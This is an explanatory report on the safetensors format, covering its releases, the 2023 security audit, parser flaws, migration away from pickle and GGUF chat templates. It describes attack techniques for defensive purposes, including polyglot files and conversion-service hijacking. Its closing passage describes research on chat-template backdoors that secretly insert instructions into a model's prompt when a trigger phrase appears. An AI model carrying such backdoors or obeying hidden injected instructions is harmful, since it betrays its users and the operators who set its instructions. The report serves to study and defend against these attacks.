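The safetensors developers are moving away from PyTorch's memory mapping. PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, a 2026 update on the foundation's projects, describes work on loading tensors onto Nvidia GPUs faster. Several threads would read the file at once into pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that a GPU can copy from it directly. The developers are also exploring transfers straight from disk to the GPU. They have not determined whether the change is feasible, because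 it relies on DLPack, a standard for passing tensors between libraries, and some frameworks may not support it.

### Version 0.8.0 and the list of number types

Version 0.8.0, released on 9 June 2026, added a `backend` setting that offers pread as an alternative to memory mapping, according to the release notes reproduced in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026). Pread is a system call that copies a given number of bytes from a given position in a file into the program's own memory. The developers recommend it for particular kinds of processor and operating system but do not name them.

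On Apple's chips, where the CPU and GPU share memory, the new version loads tensors directly into a buffer that the GPU can use. Saving on these machines is about 30% faster. Python programs can also save several files in parallel, because the library now releases Python's global lock, which otherwise lets only one thread run at a time. Developers who call the lowest-level saving functions have to change their code, but the file format and the usual functions stay the same.

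The release also added two 8-bit floating-point types for AMD hardware. A safetensors file can use only the dtypes on the library's list, which has grown as developers have used smaller numbers to save memory. docs.rs' *Enum safetensors::tensor::Dtype* lists 13 types for version 0.3.1 and 15 for version 0.4.1.

| Version | Released | Types on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.1 | April 2023 | 13: Booleans, integers of 8 to 64 bits, and floating-point numbers of 16 to 64 bits |
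| 0.4.1 | November 2023 | 15: also two 8-bit floating-point types |
| 0.7.0 | November 2025 | 20: also one 4-bit, two 6-bit and another 8-bit type, and complex numbers |
| 0.8.0 | June 2026 | also two 8-bit types for AMD hardware |

Two types with the same number of bits can represent different values. F8_E4M3 has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction, while F8_E5M2 has five for the exponent and two for the fraction. The AMD types divide their bits in the same two ways, but most byte patterns represent half the value they do in the older types. If a file labelled an AMD tensor with the corresponding older type's name, most of its weights would be doubled when the model loaded.

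Each element of the smallest dtypes takes up less than a byte. Two 4-bit elements fit in one byte, but three take 12 bits, and the loader rejects that tensor because every tensor has to end on a byte boundary. Because the list of dtypes is fixed, an older version of the library rejects any file that contains a newer dtype, even if the program needs only the other tensors.

Hugging Face plans to add formal support for integers smaller than a byte and for formats that compress weights in blocks. Patry and colleagues published two release candidates of version 0.9.0 in September 2026, but 0.8.0 was still the latest stable release in late November.

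### Hugging Face's comparison of formats

The library's README compares safetensors with nine other ways of storing models, under seven headings such as safety, lazy loading and file size. Safetensors meets every criterion except flexibility, which the README defines as the ability to save custom code and use it later. The author calls the comparison "my very personal and probably biased view". Its criteria are the ones that safetensors was designed to meet, but most of the specific objections to other formats are accurate:

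| Format | Main objection | What the objection leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | runs arbitrary code | PyTorch's restricted loader blocks most attacks, with two serious flaws so far |
| HDF5, a format for scientific data | memory-safety bugs and a library of 210,000 lines | the README otherwise considers it a great fit |
| SavedModel | specific to TensorFlow | its graphs can also read and write files |
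| MessagePack | no control over layout for lazy loading | hooks in the loading program can lead back to pickle |
| Protocol Buffers | a 2 GB limit on file size | ONNX avoids the limit by keeping data in separate files |
| NumPy's zip archives | no BF16, extra copying, and zip bombs, small archives that expand to an enormous size | arrays of Python objects contain pickles |

The README's clearest mistake is classifying SavedModel as safe. It defines a safe format as one where a user can open a random download and "expect not to run arbitrary code", but TensorFlow's own security policy advises users to assume the opposite. The classification appears to be based on SavedModel's encoding, Protocol Buffers, rather than the graph inside it.

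The safetensors README's comparison with HDF5 is out of date. It puts the library at about 400 lines, but in version 0.7.0 the main source file alone has 889, counting comments but not tests. The library is still a tiny fraction of HDF5's size, which makes it much easier to audit.

### What the format leaves out

As with Flax, a safetensors file can't hold a model object, an optimiser or a function, so the loading program has to create them. Saving a checkpoint for resuming training therefore takes more planning than with pickle. The optimiser's running averages are tensors and can go in the file, and the step number can be stored as a one-element tensor or as a string in `__metadata__`.

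The format also doesn't store PyTorch's strides, the number of elements to move to reach the next row or column. PyTorch can transpose "w" without moving any data by swapping its strides from (2, 1) to (1, 2). To save the transposed tensor in safetensors, a program has to rewrite the values in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Patry had yet to see a case where storing strides seemed useful. Leaving them out can save space when saving a slice, because the file holds only the slice's elements, whereas `torch.save` writes the whole tensor it was taken from.

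Shared tensors are more of a problem. Many language models use the same matrix to turn words into numbers at the input and numbers back into words at the output. PyTorch stores the matrix once under two names. A safetensors header can't do this, because two entries with the same offsets look exactly like the JSON attack and fail step 6. A program must either write the matrix twice, which would add 154 MB for GPT-2, or save it under one name and restore the link itself after loading.

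The header comes first, so a program has to know the name, shape and dtype of every tensor before it can write any data. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) calls this a design flaw because saving takes two passes. The extra pass adds little work for a finished model, since it needs only the tensor descriptions. It is a bigger problem for a program that converts a large model one tensor at a time and doesn't know in advance what the results will be.

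The same article criticises the relative offsets, which readers have to adjust before they can use them. Absolute positions would be circular in this layout, because they depend on the header's length, which depends on how many digits the positions have. The layout also makes files slow to change. Adding a second tensor to the file for "w" would need far more than the seven spare spaces in the header, so all the data would have to move. For the same reason, adding one small tensor to a 10 GB model means rewriting all 10 GB.

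The mmapped.blog article proposes moving the header to the end of the file and starting the file with a few fixed bytes that identify the format and its version, which safetensors lacks. A program could then write tensors as they became ready, use absolute positions, and add a tensor by overwriting only the old header. However, a program receiving a model over a network as a continuous stream would have to store all the data before it could read the name, shape or dtype of the first tensor. The article does not identify this or any other disadvantage.

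## What the 2023 security audit of safetensors found

Safetensors was meant to protect users from malicious files, so its backers paid outsiders to look for flaws before making it a default format. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face ordered the review with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and Stability AI, known for its image generators. Trail of Bits did the work. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) names EleutherAI as the client, as does Trail of Bits' catalogue of its audits. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI agreed to publish the full report.

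Two consultants reviewed safetensors from 20 to 24 March 2023, for a total of two person-weeks. They asked whether an attacker could run code through the library or crash it, whether it checked its input well enough, and whether it had enough tests. They also asked whether the format's specification was precise enough for two parsers to interpret a file the same way.

The consultants read the source code of the Rust library and its Python wrapper, ran tools that look for risky code and outdated dependencies, and wrote property tests. These tests generate random inputs and check a rule that should hold for all of them, in this case that saving tensors and loading them again returns the same tensors.

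The auditors reported ten findings, none of high severity, and found no way for a safetensors file to run code when loaded. They rated the library's memory safety as strong, but its arithmetic, input checks and documentation as weak. The core library contained only ordinary Rust code. If a missing check lets such code try to read outside an array, the program stops with an error, called a panic, instead of reading whatever lies next in memory. Most of the core library's flaws could therefore cause nothing worse than a crash.

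| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The loader doesn't compare offsets with the size of the data | medium | added the check |
| 2. Size calculations can overflow | medium | added overflow checks |
| 3. The loader accepts empty tensors | informational | banned them, then allowed them again |
| 4. The slicing code doesn't check requests against the tensor's shape | low | added the check |
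| 5. Few tests use malicious input | medium | added tests and more input checks |
| 6. Saving could panic if the header can't become JSON | informational | removed the cause of the panic |
| 7. JSON parsers can disagree about a header | low | clarified the documentation |
| 8. The tool for converting PyTorch files loads pickle unsafely | undetermined | added a warning and a confirmation prompt |
| 9. Most Python dependencies have no minimum version | low | set versions |
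| 10. The loader doesn't check for NaN or infinity | informational | documented this |

Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes on 26 April 2023 and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, all except the one on empty tensors. For findings 7 and 10, "resolved" meant only that Hugging Face had changed the documentation.

### Files that are valid in two formats

The audited loader checked that each tensor started where the previous one ended, but it never compared the last offset with the amount of data in the file. Someone could cut the 16 data bytes off the 88-byte file for "w", and the loader would accept the remaining 72 bytes. The program would panic only when it tried to access "w". The loader would also accept any extra bytes at the end of the file.

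An attacker could make a polyglot file by appending a zip archive as those extra bytes. Keras, a neural-network library, stores its models in such archives, so a safetensors loader could read one set of weights while Keras read a different model, perhaps one with a backdoor. A company could test the safetensors weights and then unknowingly run the Keras model.

Dahlgren and colleagues made four working polyglots that combined safetensors with Keras, ZIP, PDF and TFRecords, a TensorFlow format for storing data. Their report is itself a polyglot that opens as a PDF and can be unzipped to get the four examples.

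Hugging Face's fix makes the loader reject appended data, but the audit also described a trick that uses the start of the file. Files in many formats begin with a signature, a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies the format. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, so an attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature and pad the header with spaces to that length.

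The limit on header length blocks some of these matches. The first eight bytes of a PDF would give a header length of about four quintillion, so the loader would reject the file because its limit is 100,000,000. A zip archive usually begins with the bytes 50 4b 03 04, which give a length of 67,324,752 if four zero bytes follow, and that is below the limit. Dahlgren and colleagues warned Hugging Face to consider these matches before changing the limit.

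### Overflow and slicing

The audited loader did not check for overflow when it multiplied a tensor's dimensions. By default, Rust detects overflows in the debug builds that developers use for testing, but not in the release builds that users run. A file with enormous dimensions could therefore pass validation and cause a panic later.

The slicing flaw depended on what the calling program requested, not on the file. Suppose a program asked for the first three columns of the first row of "w", which has only two columns. The old code would have returned 1, 2 and 3, although 3 belongs to the second row. If the program had asked for three columns of both rows, the code would have tried to read past the end of the data and panicked. Hugging Face added a check of the requested slice against the tensor's shape, but a user later reported another panic from an out-of-range index in the slicing code.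 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists that report as closed.

Overflow also remained possible elsewhere in the library. *safetensors-poc* (Gachara, 2026) describes an unchecked multiplication in `TensorView::new`, which combines a shape with a block of data. Given the shape [2³², 2³²] and no data, the function calculates a size of zero and accepts the combination. The program then panics when it tries to read a slice.

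Gachara rated this flaw as high severity, which seems too high. In the version 0.7.0 source on docs.rs, the loader doesn't use this function for the tensors in a file. It creates their views directly from header entries that it has already validated. A malicious file therefore can't cause the panic by itself. A program would have to take a shape from an attacker and pass it to the function.

Tests might have caught some of these mistakes. At the time of the audit, the library's tests ran more than 87% of its lines, but few tests used invalid files. The developers have since adopted property tests like those the auditors wrote. Version 0.7.0 runs each test with 20 random cases, while the auditors' example used 100.

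### Empty tensors and NaN

A tensor with the shape [0, 2] has no elements and so contains no data. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended rejecting such tensors. Hugging Face did so, but allowed them again after it emerged that PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them.

*SafeTensors F002 Zero-Size Offset Bypass*, a 2026 report, describes a side effect in which the loader accepts both an empty tensor with the offsets [0, 0] and a non-empty one with the offsets [0, 4], although they start at the same position. Software that identifies tensors by their starting position, such as a cache or a scanner, might confuse them. The report does not claim that this allows code execution. The side effect also doesn't bring back the attack in which many tensors share one large block of data, because an empty tensor has no bytes.

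NaN is a more practical concern because any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so a single such weight can make a model's whole output useless. Hugging Face chose to document that files may contain NaN and infinities instead of rejecting them. Checking would require the loader to read every value, which would defeat lazy loading, and an attacker could ruin a model with ordinary numbers anyway.

### One header read in two ways

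Two JSON parsers can disagree about a header that uses the same name twice. Suppose a file contains two blocks of 16 bytes and this header:

```
{"v":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},
 "w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[16,32]},
 "v":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[16,32]},
 "w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry for each name, so "w" gets the first block. A popular parser for the Go language, buger/jsonparser, keeps the first entry, so "w" gets the second block. Both readings cover all the data without gaps or overlaps, so checking the offsets would not reveal the problem. This is a parser differential, meaning that two parsers read the same bytes as different content. If a scanner used one parser and a server used the other, the scanner could approve a different model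 from the one the server runs.

In version 0.7.0, Hugging Face's own loader rejects an entry that gives its shape twice but still accepts a repeated tensor name. Dahlgren and colleagues wrote that the loader rejects duplicate keys, which is only partly true of this version.

JSON parsers have also differed in how they handle very large numbers and Unicode escapes, which represent characters by their code numbers. Hugging Face's documentation leaves such details to serde_json, the Rust library that parses the header, and allows for changes if safety requires them. A developer writing a loader in another language therefore has to match serde_json's behaviour as well as follow the written specification.

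### Flaws in other safetensors parsers

EleutherAI said the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is accurate for the loader but not for the conversion tool in the same repository. EleutherAI also acknowledged that no audit can prove the absence of flaws. This audit was short and covered a single implementation.

Many programs read safetensors files with their own code, and some of that code repeats mistakes that Hugging Face has fixed. The overflow in safetensors-cpp, a separate C++ reader, is essentially the same bug as finding 2. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* uses the shape [4194305, 4194305, 211106198978564], whose dimensions multiply to about 3.7 × 10²⁷, but in 64-bit arithmetic the product wraps round to 4. The mistake could cause a panic in Rust, but in C++ it allowed a write outside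 the buffer, which is more serious because attackers can sometimes use such writes to run code.

The same project's newer interface for C programs has a different flaw. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a 75-byte file that declares a tensor of a million F32 elements but contains only four bytes of data. The interface has a validation function that catches the mismatch, but its loading functions never call it. A program that relies on the declared shape will read far past the end of the data. This could expose other memory or crash the program, but it does not by itself let an attacker run code. The report found no programs that use the interface.

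Other reports from 2026 describe only crashes:

| Loader | Malformed file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| oLLM | 13 bytes, with a header that isn't JSON | uncaught Python error |
| exllamav2 | a header that isn't JSON | uncaught Python error |
| fastsafetensors | about 80 bytes, with an unknown dtype | uncaught Python error |

These come from *ollm (oLLM) header DoS*, *Malformed safetensors DoS PoC* and *fastsafetensors header DoS*. Refusing to load such a file is correct. The crash matters mainly for a service that loads models from strangers, because one bad upload could stop the process for everyone. fastsafetensors is an optional loader in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models.

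Payments for finding flaws may explain why so many small ones have been reported. Several of the reports were submitted to huntr, a bug-bounty site. huntr's *New top bounty* offers up to $3,000 for a flaw in a model format other than pickle, and up to $1,500 for one in pickle. The finders set the severity ratings in their submissions. Snyk listed no known security issues for Hugging Face's Python package in 2026.

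Other model-file parsers have memory errors like those in safetensors-cpp. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) found that memory corruption remains a critical problem in these parsers, even for formats that are supposed to be safe.

### Whether to change the format

Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended three changes to the format: a signature, a version number, and a binary header in place of JSON. A signature would help programs recognise the file and would stop an attacker from disguising the header length as another format's signature. A version number would make later changes easier to manage. At present, an old loader that encounters a new dtype can't distinguish a damaged file from one that is newer than the library. The mmapped.blog article on tensor files also proposed a signature and a version number, on the grounds that "all self-respecting file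 formats need versioning".

The case for a binary header is that developers could describe it completely in Kaitai Struct, a language for specifying file layouts. A tool can then generate parsers for many programming languages from that description, so there would be fewer differences in how those parsers read a file.

Hugging Face has made none of these changes. In its documentation, it defends JSON as readable and says that parsing it takes little time compared with loading the weights. In 2026 it still described the format there as "intentionally simple". After the audit, EleutherAI cited the small number of changes to the format as a sign of stability and announced a version 1.0 "in the near future", but the developers had still not released it more than three years later.

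Compatibility is a good reason not to change the layout now. If new files began with a signature of eight letters, existing loaders would read those letters as a header length far above the limit and reject the file. New loaders would have to keep accepting the old layout for years, and attackers could keep using it. The change would have been much easier in 2023, which is why Dahlgren and colleagues urged Hugging Face to add the signature and version number before more people adopted the format.

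The changes would also have prevented fewer problems than they might seem to. An attacker could still hide a zip archive in the last tensor of a file with a signature. A binary header could list the same name twice unless its specification banned duplicates and every parser enforced the ban. Both memory flaws in safetensors-cpp came from missing checks on sizes and offsets, and a loader with a binary header would need the same checks.

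Another of the auditors' recommendations would address those flaws more directly, without changing the format. They advised Hugging Face to publish test files so that developers of other parsers could check that their code accepts and rejects the same files as the official loader. A file with overflowing dimensions would have exposed the C++ flaw, and one with too little data would have exposed the flaw in the C interface.

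## Moving Hugging Face models from pickle to safetensors

The published audit allowed Hugging Face to make safetensors the default format for saving PyTorch models in Transformers, its library for downloading and running models. Transformers made this change in version 4.35, released in November 2023. Users who train and upload a model with a recent version publish a safetensors file without having to choose the format.

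Hugging Face built an online tool to convert models that people had already uploaded as pickles, which the new default did not affect. A user enters the address of a repository, the folder where the site keeps a model's files. The tool loads the PyTorch file, writes the weights to a new file called `model.safetensors`, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can merge, close or ignore. Casey and colleagues date the first recorded conversion to 7 November 2022. Users can request conversion of any public repository, including other people's. Since March 2023 the pull requests have come from one automated account, SFConvertBot, rather than from the person who made the request.

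Hugging Face also discourages new pickles. Its site lists the names that a pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones, although its scanner raises many false alarms. A function in the company's client library saves PyTorch models as safetensors files and splits large models into pieces of 5 GB. According to a comment in the code, the option to save as pickle is deprecated and will disappear in a future version.

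### Conversions of old repositories

Casey and colleagues studied how owners of existing models responded. In August 2024 they collected details of 996,939 model repositories. They kept those that were created before safetensors came out in September 2022, were last changed in 2024, and contained at least one model file. That left 1,032 accessible repositories. Hugging Face records each change to a repository as a commit, and 4,889 commits in the sample added or changed model files. The researchers identified each file's format mainly from its contents. For example, they counted a file as safetensors if its first eight bytes gave the length of a well-formed JSON header.

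Only 418 of those commits, or 9%, added safetensors files. The first three came six days after the format's release, in the repositories of two language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One person, who also contributed code to safetensors, made all three. Almost 96% of the 418 commits merged a pull request from the conversion tool. Most of the others came after November 2023, when Transformers changed its default.

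Many of these conversions may have been part of a batch, since the tool made 131 of them, almost a third of the total, on 27 March 2024. The sampling method may exaggerate the tool's share. Merging a pull request changes a repository, so an old repository untouched for years would enter the sample if its owner merged a conversion in 2024. The sample also leaves out every repository created after safetensors appeared, so the study's finding that PyTorch's own format was still the most common in 2024 applies only to older models.

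Casey and colleagues also counted the tool's pull requests across the whole site and found more than 43,000 in 35,094 repositories. Owners had merged 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The merged share rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. The share was 93% among pull requests made by Hugging Face staff.

The researchers suggest that other developers may not trust the tool or the format. A simpler explanation for at least some of the open requests is that anyone can ask for a conversion, so many owners received a pull request they had not asked for, and some had probably stopped maintaining the model. Only 27 of the pull requests had two or more comments written by people, too few to show why tens of thousands stayed open.

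### What developers thought of the format

In those 27 discussions, the main concern was whether the converted file still worked. Some developers reported missing files, worse performance, or a corrupted file that crashed on loading. One found that the converted file always gave the original model's output rather than the refined version's. In a repository run by Hugging Face, developers discussed automating the checks people were doing by hand. The tool already ran some checks on the converted model, but it did not compare hidden states, the intermediate results inside the network.

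Casey and colleagues also searched the programming forum Stack Overflow, the code-hosting site GitHub and the conversion tool's discussion board. They ranked the Stack Overflow and GitHub results by how closely the text matched a query about safetensors, kept the top results from each, and removed irrelevant items by hand. This left 418 discussions, coincidentally the same as the number of commits. Two of the researchers read all the discussions and labelled their subjects. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

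The labels fell into five groups: safe serialisation in general, improvements to safetensors support, particular models, learning to use the format, and errors. Many people wanted to know how to load a file. Others were adding support to their own projects. One project, safejax, saves the parameters of Flax models as safetensors, giving users an alternative to Flax's MessagePack files. Another developer turned safetensors off because a model could not be saved in that format.

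Not everyone switched to safetensors for security. When one developer questioned the point of the format, another replied that it was less a precaution than a way to save time, because the files loaded much faster into the program they used. Hugging Face's developers told a similar critic that an attacker with the password of one employee who had permission to change a company's models could replace the weight files with malicious pickles and reach everyone who used those models.

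Safetensors stores the bytes of each tensor unchanged, so the format is unlikely to have caused the reported changes in behaviour, which Casey and colleagues take as a possible sign that it damages a model's weights. Mistakes in converting or loading the file are more plausible causes. A converter might pick the wrong checkpoint, or save a shared tensor under only one of its names. If the loading program then does not restore the link between the names, part of the model is left without its trained weights. The discussions cannot show how often any of this happens, since people tend to post when something has gone wrong.

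### How much pickle remains

Before building PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues carried out a larger census of Hugging Face, covering ten points over about two years. They used two existing datasets for January to October 2023 and collected their own data in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025. They included only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, so that abandoned experiments would not dominate the results. They identified formats by file extension, which is less reliable than reading the contents but practical for thousands of repositories.

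The last measurement, in March 2025, gave these figures:

| Measure | March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | 16,661 |
| Share containing at least one pickle model | 44.9% |
| Share containing only pickle models | 21% |
| Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle and safetensors | 1.70 billion |
| Monthly downloads of repositories with only pickle | over 400 million |
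| Pickle-only models among the 100 most downloaded | 29 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Kellas and colleagues count 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the total rather than 21%. More than 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel, which have the staff to convert them.

Downloads of pickle models were still rising two and a half years after the release of safetensors, partly because Hugging Face itself was growing. The first measurement had only 2,296 repositories above the threshold, about a seventh of the final number, so pickle downloads could rise even while pickle's share of the site fell. The download figures also count repositories rather than the files people loaded. Someone who downloads a repository with both formats may never load the pickle file, so the 1.70 billion downloads are an upper limit on exposure. Most users of the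 pickle-only repositories, however, had no other file to load.

Qin and colleagues found pickle in only 9.3% of the popular repositories they examined from the year to June 2026. That figure is not directly comparable with 44.9%, because it excludes older repositories, which include many of the most used models. Together, the figures suggest that most developers now publish new models without pickle, but that older pickle files are still in use.

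Kellas and colleagues expected pickle to remain a risk for several more years. PyTorch is still the main framework for developing models, and its users are familiar with its pickle-based saving function. Conversion can also introduce incompatibilities, as the complaints about Hugging Face's tool suggest.

### Repositories with both formats

Converting a model usually leaves the old file in place. Of the repositories in Casey and colleagues' sample that had adopted safetensors, 98.7% still contained their old PyTorch files. Owners keep them for programs that do not support safetensors or that load the old file by name.

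Suppose a repository contains both a pickle file, `pytorch_model.bin`, and a safetensors file, `model.safetensors`. A recent version of Transformers loads the safetensors file. An older program, or a script that passes `pytorch_model.bin` to `torch.load`, runs the pickle. An attacker who gained write access to the repository could replace only the pickle. Anyone who checked the safetensors file would find nothing wrong, and most users would notice no change, but the script's users would load the malicious file. PyTorch's restricted loader would stop most such attacks, unless the script had turned it off.

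The two files can also end up with different weights by accident. Casey and colleagues give the example of an owner who updates `pytorch_model.bin` but forgets to update `model.safetensors`. Users whose software loads the safer format then get the outdated weights, so their results differ from those of users whose software loads the pickle file.

Casey and colleagues recommend deleting the old files, which removes both problems for anyone who downloads the current version. Deleting them also breaks any program that still needs the pickle. The deleted files remain in the repository's history, so a program that requests an earlier version can still load them. Users can protect themselves without waiting for the owner by setting `use_safetensors=True` in Transformers, which stops the library from falling back on a pickle when it loads a model's weights.

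### The risk in conversion

To convert a pickle, a program has to find out which tensors it contains, usually by loading it. For the checkpoint containing "w", the converter calls `torch.load`, which runs the small program in `data.pkl` and returns a dictionary with one tensor. The converter then passes the dictionary to the safetensors library, which writes the 88-byte file.

Now suppose someone adds a few opcodes that call `print("hello")` to the start of `data.pkl`. If the converter loads the file without restrictions, it prints "hello" and then writes the same 88 bytes. The new file is safe to load and shows no trace of the extra call. Malware in place of `print` would have run on the converter's machine. It could also have changed the four values before the converter saved them, producing a valid safetensors file with the wrong weights.

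Owners who convert models they trained themselves take no new risk because they already trust the files, but converting someone else's model is risky. After the 2023 audit flagged this risk in the safetensors repository's conversion tool, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt. These help people who run the tool on their own computers and can decide whether to trust a file, but they give little protection to an online service that converts whatever model a stranger submits.

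In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer published research on that online service. According to Casey and colleagues, an attacker could hijack the service because it used `torch.load` to open the models it was converting. The attacker only had to upload a malicious model and request its conversion, and the service's machine would run the code in the pickle.

An attacker who controlled the conversion service could have altered the weights of models that other users submitted to it. The service also opened pull requests as SFConvertBot, an account that model owners had reason to trust, and a malicious pull request under that name would have looked like thousands of harmless ones. The safetensors format does not protect against such tampering, because its loader checks only that the file is well formed, not where the weights came from.

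Hugging Face seems to have responded with a new version of the tool. Casey and colleagues suggest that its release explains the 131 conversions on 27 March 2024, about five weeks after HiddenLayer's article, but they found no concrete evidence for this.

A safer converter can use PyTorch's restricted loader, which handles most files. To convert a model it rejects, the user has to extend the loader's list of permitted names, use a tool such as PickleBall, or load the file without restrictions in a sandbox. The sandbox should hold no passwords, and it should be discarded after each file so that a malicious model cannot interfere with the next conversion. The owner still has to check that the converted weights match the originals.

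### Safetensors in the PyTorch Foundation

On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation and also hosts PyTorch and vLLM. According to Hugging Face's announcement, the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and code repository and governs the project. The file format and the library's functions did not change.

The transfer matters most to companies that depend on the format and did not want a single competitor to own it. It also gave outside contributors a documented way to become maintainers. Day-to-day control changed less, because the two core maintainers, both from Hugging Face, still lead the project and sit on its technical steering committee. Luc Georges, one of the maintainers, and Lysandre Debut, Hugging Face's head of open source, describe the move in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation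 Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) as a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default".

Achieving that would require changing PyTorch itself, where `torch.save` still writes pickles. In its announcement, Hugging Face described working with the PyTorch team to let PyTorch's core save and load models with safetensors. PyTorch had already taken a smaller step in version 2.8. The release notes list safetensors support in Distributed Checkpointing, the part of the library that saves models spread across many processors.

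PyTorch 2.13, released in July 2026, added support for reading safetensors files. Users can now load one with `torch.load("foo.safetensors")` without installing the separate safetensors library. PyTorch (2026) labels the feature "API Unstable", like most new features in the release, so its behaviour may still change.

The announcement of the feature covers only loading. PyTorch's documentation for version 2.13 still gives pickle as the default for both `torch.save` and `torch.load`. Versions 2.14 (PyTorch, 2026) and 2.15 (PyTorch, 2026) followed by the end of October, and neither announcement lists a new default for saving among its main features. On 4 December, Simpson (2026) wrote in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* that version 2.16 was due before the end of the year.

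Changing the default for saving would be much harder than adding a reader. `torch.save` accepts almost any Python object, and many programs use it to save optimisers, training settings and whole models. PyTorch would have to reject objects that safetensors cannot store, save them separately, or fall back to pickle. Falling back would keep existing programs working, but users could no longer tell the file format from the call to `torch.save`.

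According to the 2.13 announcement, `torch.load` detects the file format automatically, so a program that uses it to read safetensors files also accepts pickles. If an attacker can choose which file the program opens, the program still depends on the restricted loader for protection. Calling the safetensors library directly avoids this problem because the library rejects every pickle, whatever its filename, as invalid safetensors data.

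## Code that still runs around pickle-free weights

Opening a file with the safetensors library doesn't run code from the file, but running a language model also requires a vocabulary, settings that describe the network, and instructions for converting a conversation into the model's text format. Some of these parts are programs or specify which program the library should run. GGUF stores them in the same file as the weights, while most repositories for Hugging Face's Transformers library keep them as separate files in the same folder.

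### GGUF, a whole model in one file

People who run language models on their own computers, with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama, mostly use GGUF files. The weights are usually quantised, or rounded to fewer bits, so that the model fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). Volunteers make many GGUF files because the companies that train models typically release only the full-precision weights.

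The specification, which Debian's *gguf.md* reproduces, puts a header first, then metadata, descriptions of the tensors, padding and the tensor data. Each metadata entry has a key, a type code and a value. There are 13 types, which cover integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans, strings and arrays. None of them is a function or a class, so GGUF is a data-only format. With one metadata entry for the network's architecture, "w" takes 144 bytes:

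| Position | Content | Meaning | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 47 55 46 | the signature "GGUF" | 4 |
| 4 | 03 00 00 00 | format version 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 1, then 1 | one tensor, one metadata entry | 16 |
| 24 | 20, then `general.architecture` | key, after its length | 28 |
| 52 | 08 00 00 00 | the value is a string | 4 |
| 56 | 4, then `gpt2` | value, after its length | 12 |
| 68 | 1, then `w` | tensor name, after its length | 9 |
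| 77 | 2, then 2 and 2 | two dimensions, two rows and two columns | 20 |
| 97 | 00 00 00 00 | element type 0, F32 | 4 |
| 101 | 0 | offset from the start of the tensor data | 8 |
| 109 | zeros | padding to a multiple of 32 | 19 |
| 128 | 00 00 80 3f … 00 00 80 40 | the values 1, 2, 3, 4 | 16 |

GGUF has the signature and version number that Trail of Bits recommended for safetensors. Its metadata can also hold a whole vocabulary, so the user needs no other file to run the model.

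### The chat template

A language model reads one continuous sequence of text, so to hold a conversation, the runtime has to join the messages and insert markers that show who wrote each one, in the form the model saw during training. It does this with a chat template, which is a small program written in Jinja, a text-generation language with loops, conditions and variables. GGUF stores the template as a string under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`. The template for Google's Gemma 4 runs to about 250 lines, and NobodyWho points out that every chat program therefore has to include a Jinja interpreter.

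The GGUF parser treats the template as ordinary text, just as the Protocol Buffers parser treats the operation names in a SavedModel graph. The runtime executes it later, each time it prepares a prompt. A malicious GGUF file can cause three separate problems, which need different remedies:

| Problem | What an attacker could gain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The template can reach Python or the operating system | arbitrary code execution | a sandbox around the template engine |
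| The template adds hidden instructions to the prompt | influence over the model's answers and any tools it controls | checking or replacing the template |
| The parser trusts a false length or size | a crash, exposed memory or possibly code execution | better checks in the parser |

Templates can run Python code if the runtime uses the Python version of Jinja without a sandbox. llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, had this flaw in 2024 (CVE-2024-34359). The model server SGLang had it too, and CERT/CC (2026), Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability disclosure centre, published it as CVE-2026-5760 in April 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), a malicious model could run Python code on the server once a request reached SGLang's reranking function, which orders documents by relevance. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected and rates the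 severity 9.8 out of 10.

Neither program ran the template in a sandbox. A template could break out of a flawed sandbox, but developers can fix the sandbox without changing any model files. Runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, use a restricted template engine that does not use Python.

### Templates that give the model hidden instructions

A sandboxed template can still add text to the prompt, since that is its purpose. Fogel and colleagues modified templates to behave normally unless the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase. When it did, the template put an extra instruction at the top of the prompt, before the system operator's instructions. The user never saw the extra instruction, and the weights stayed the same.

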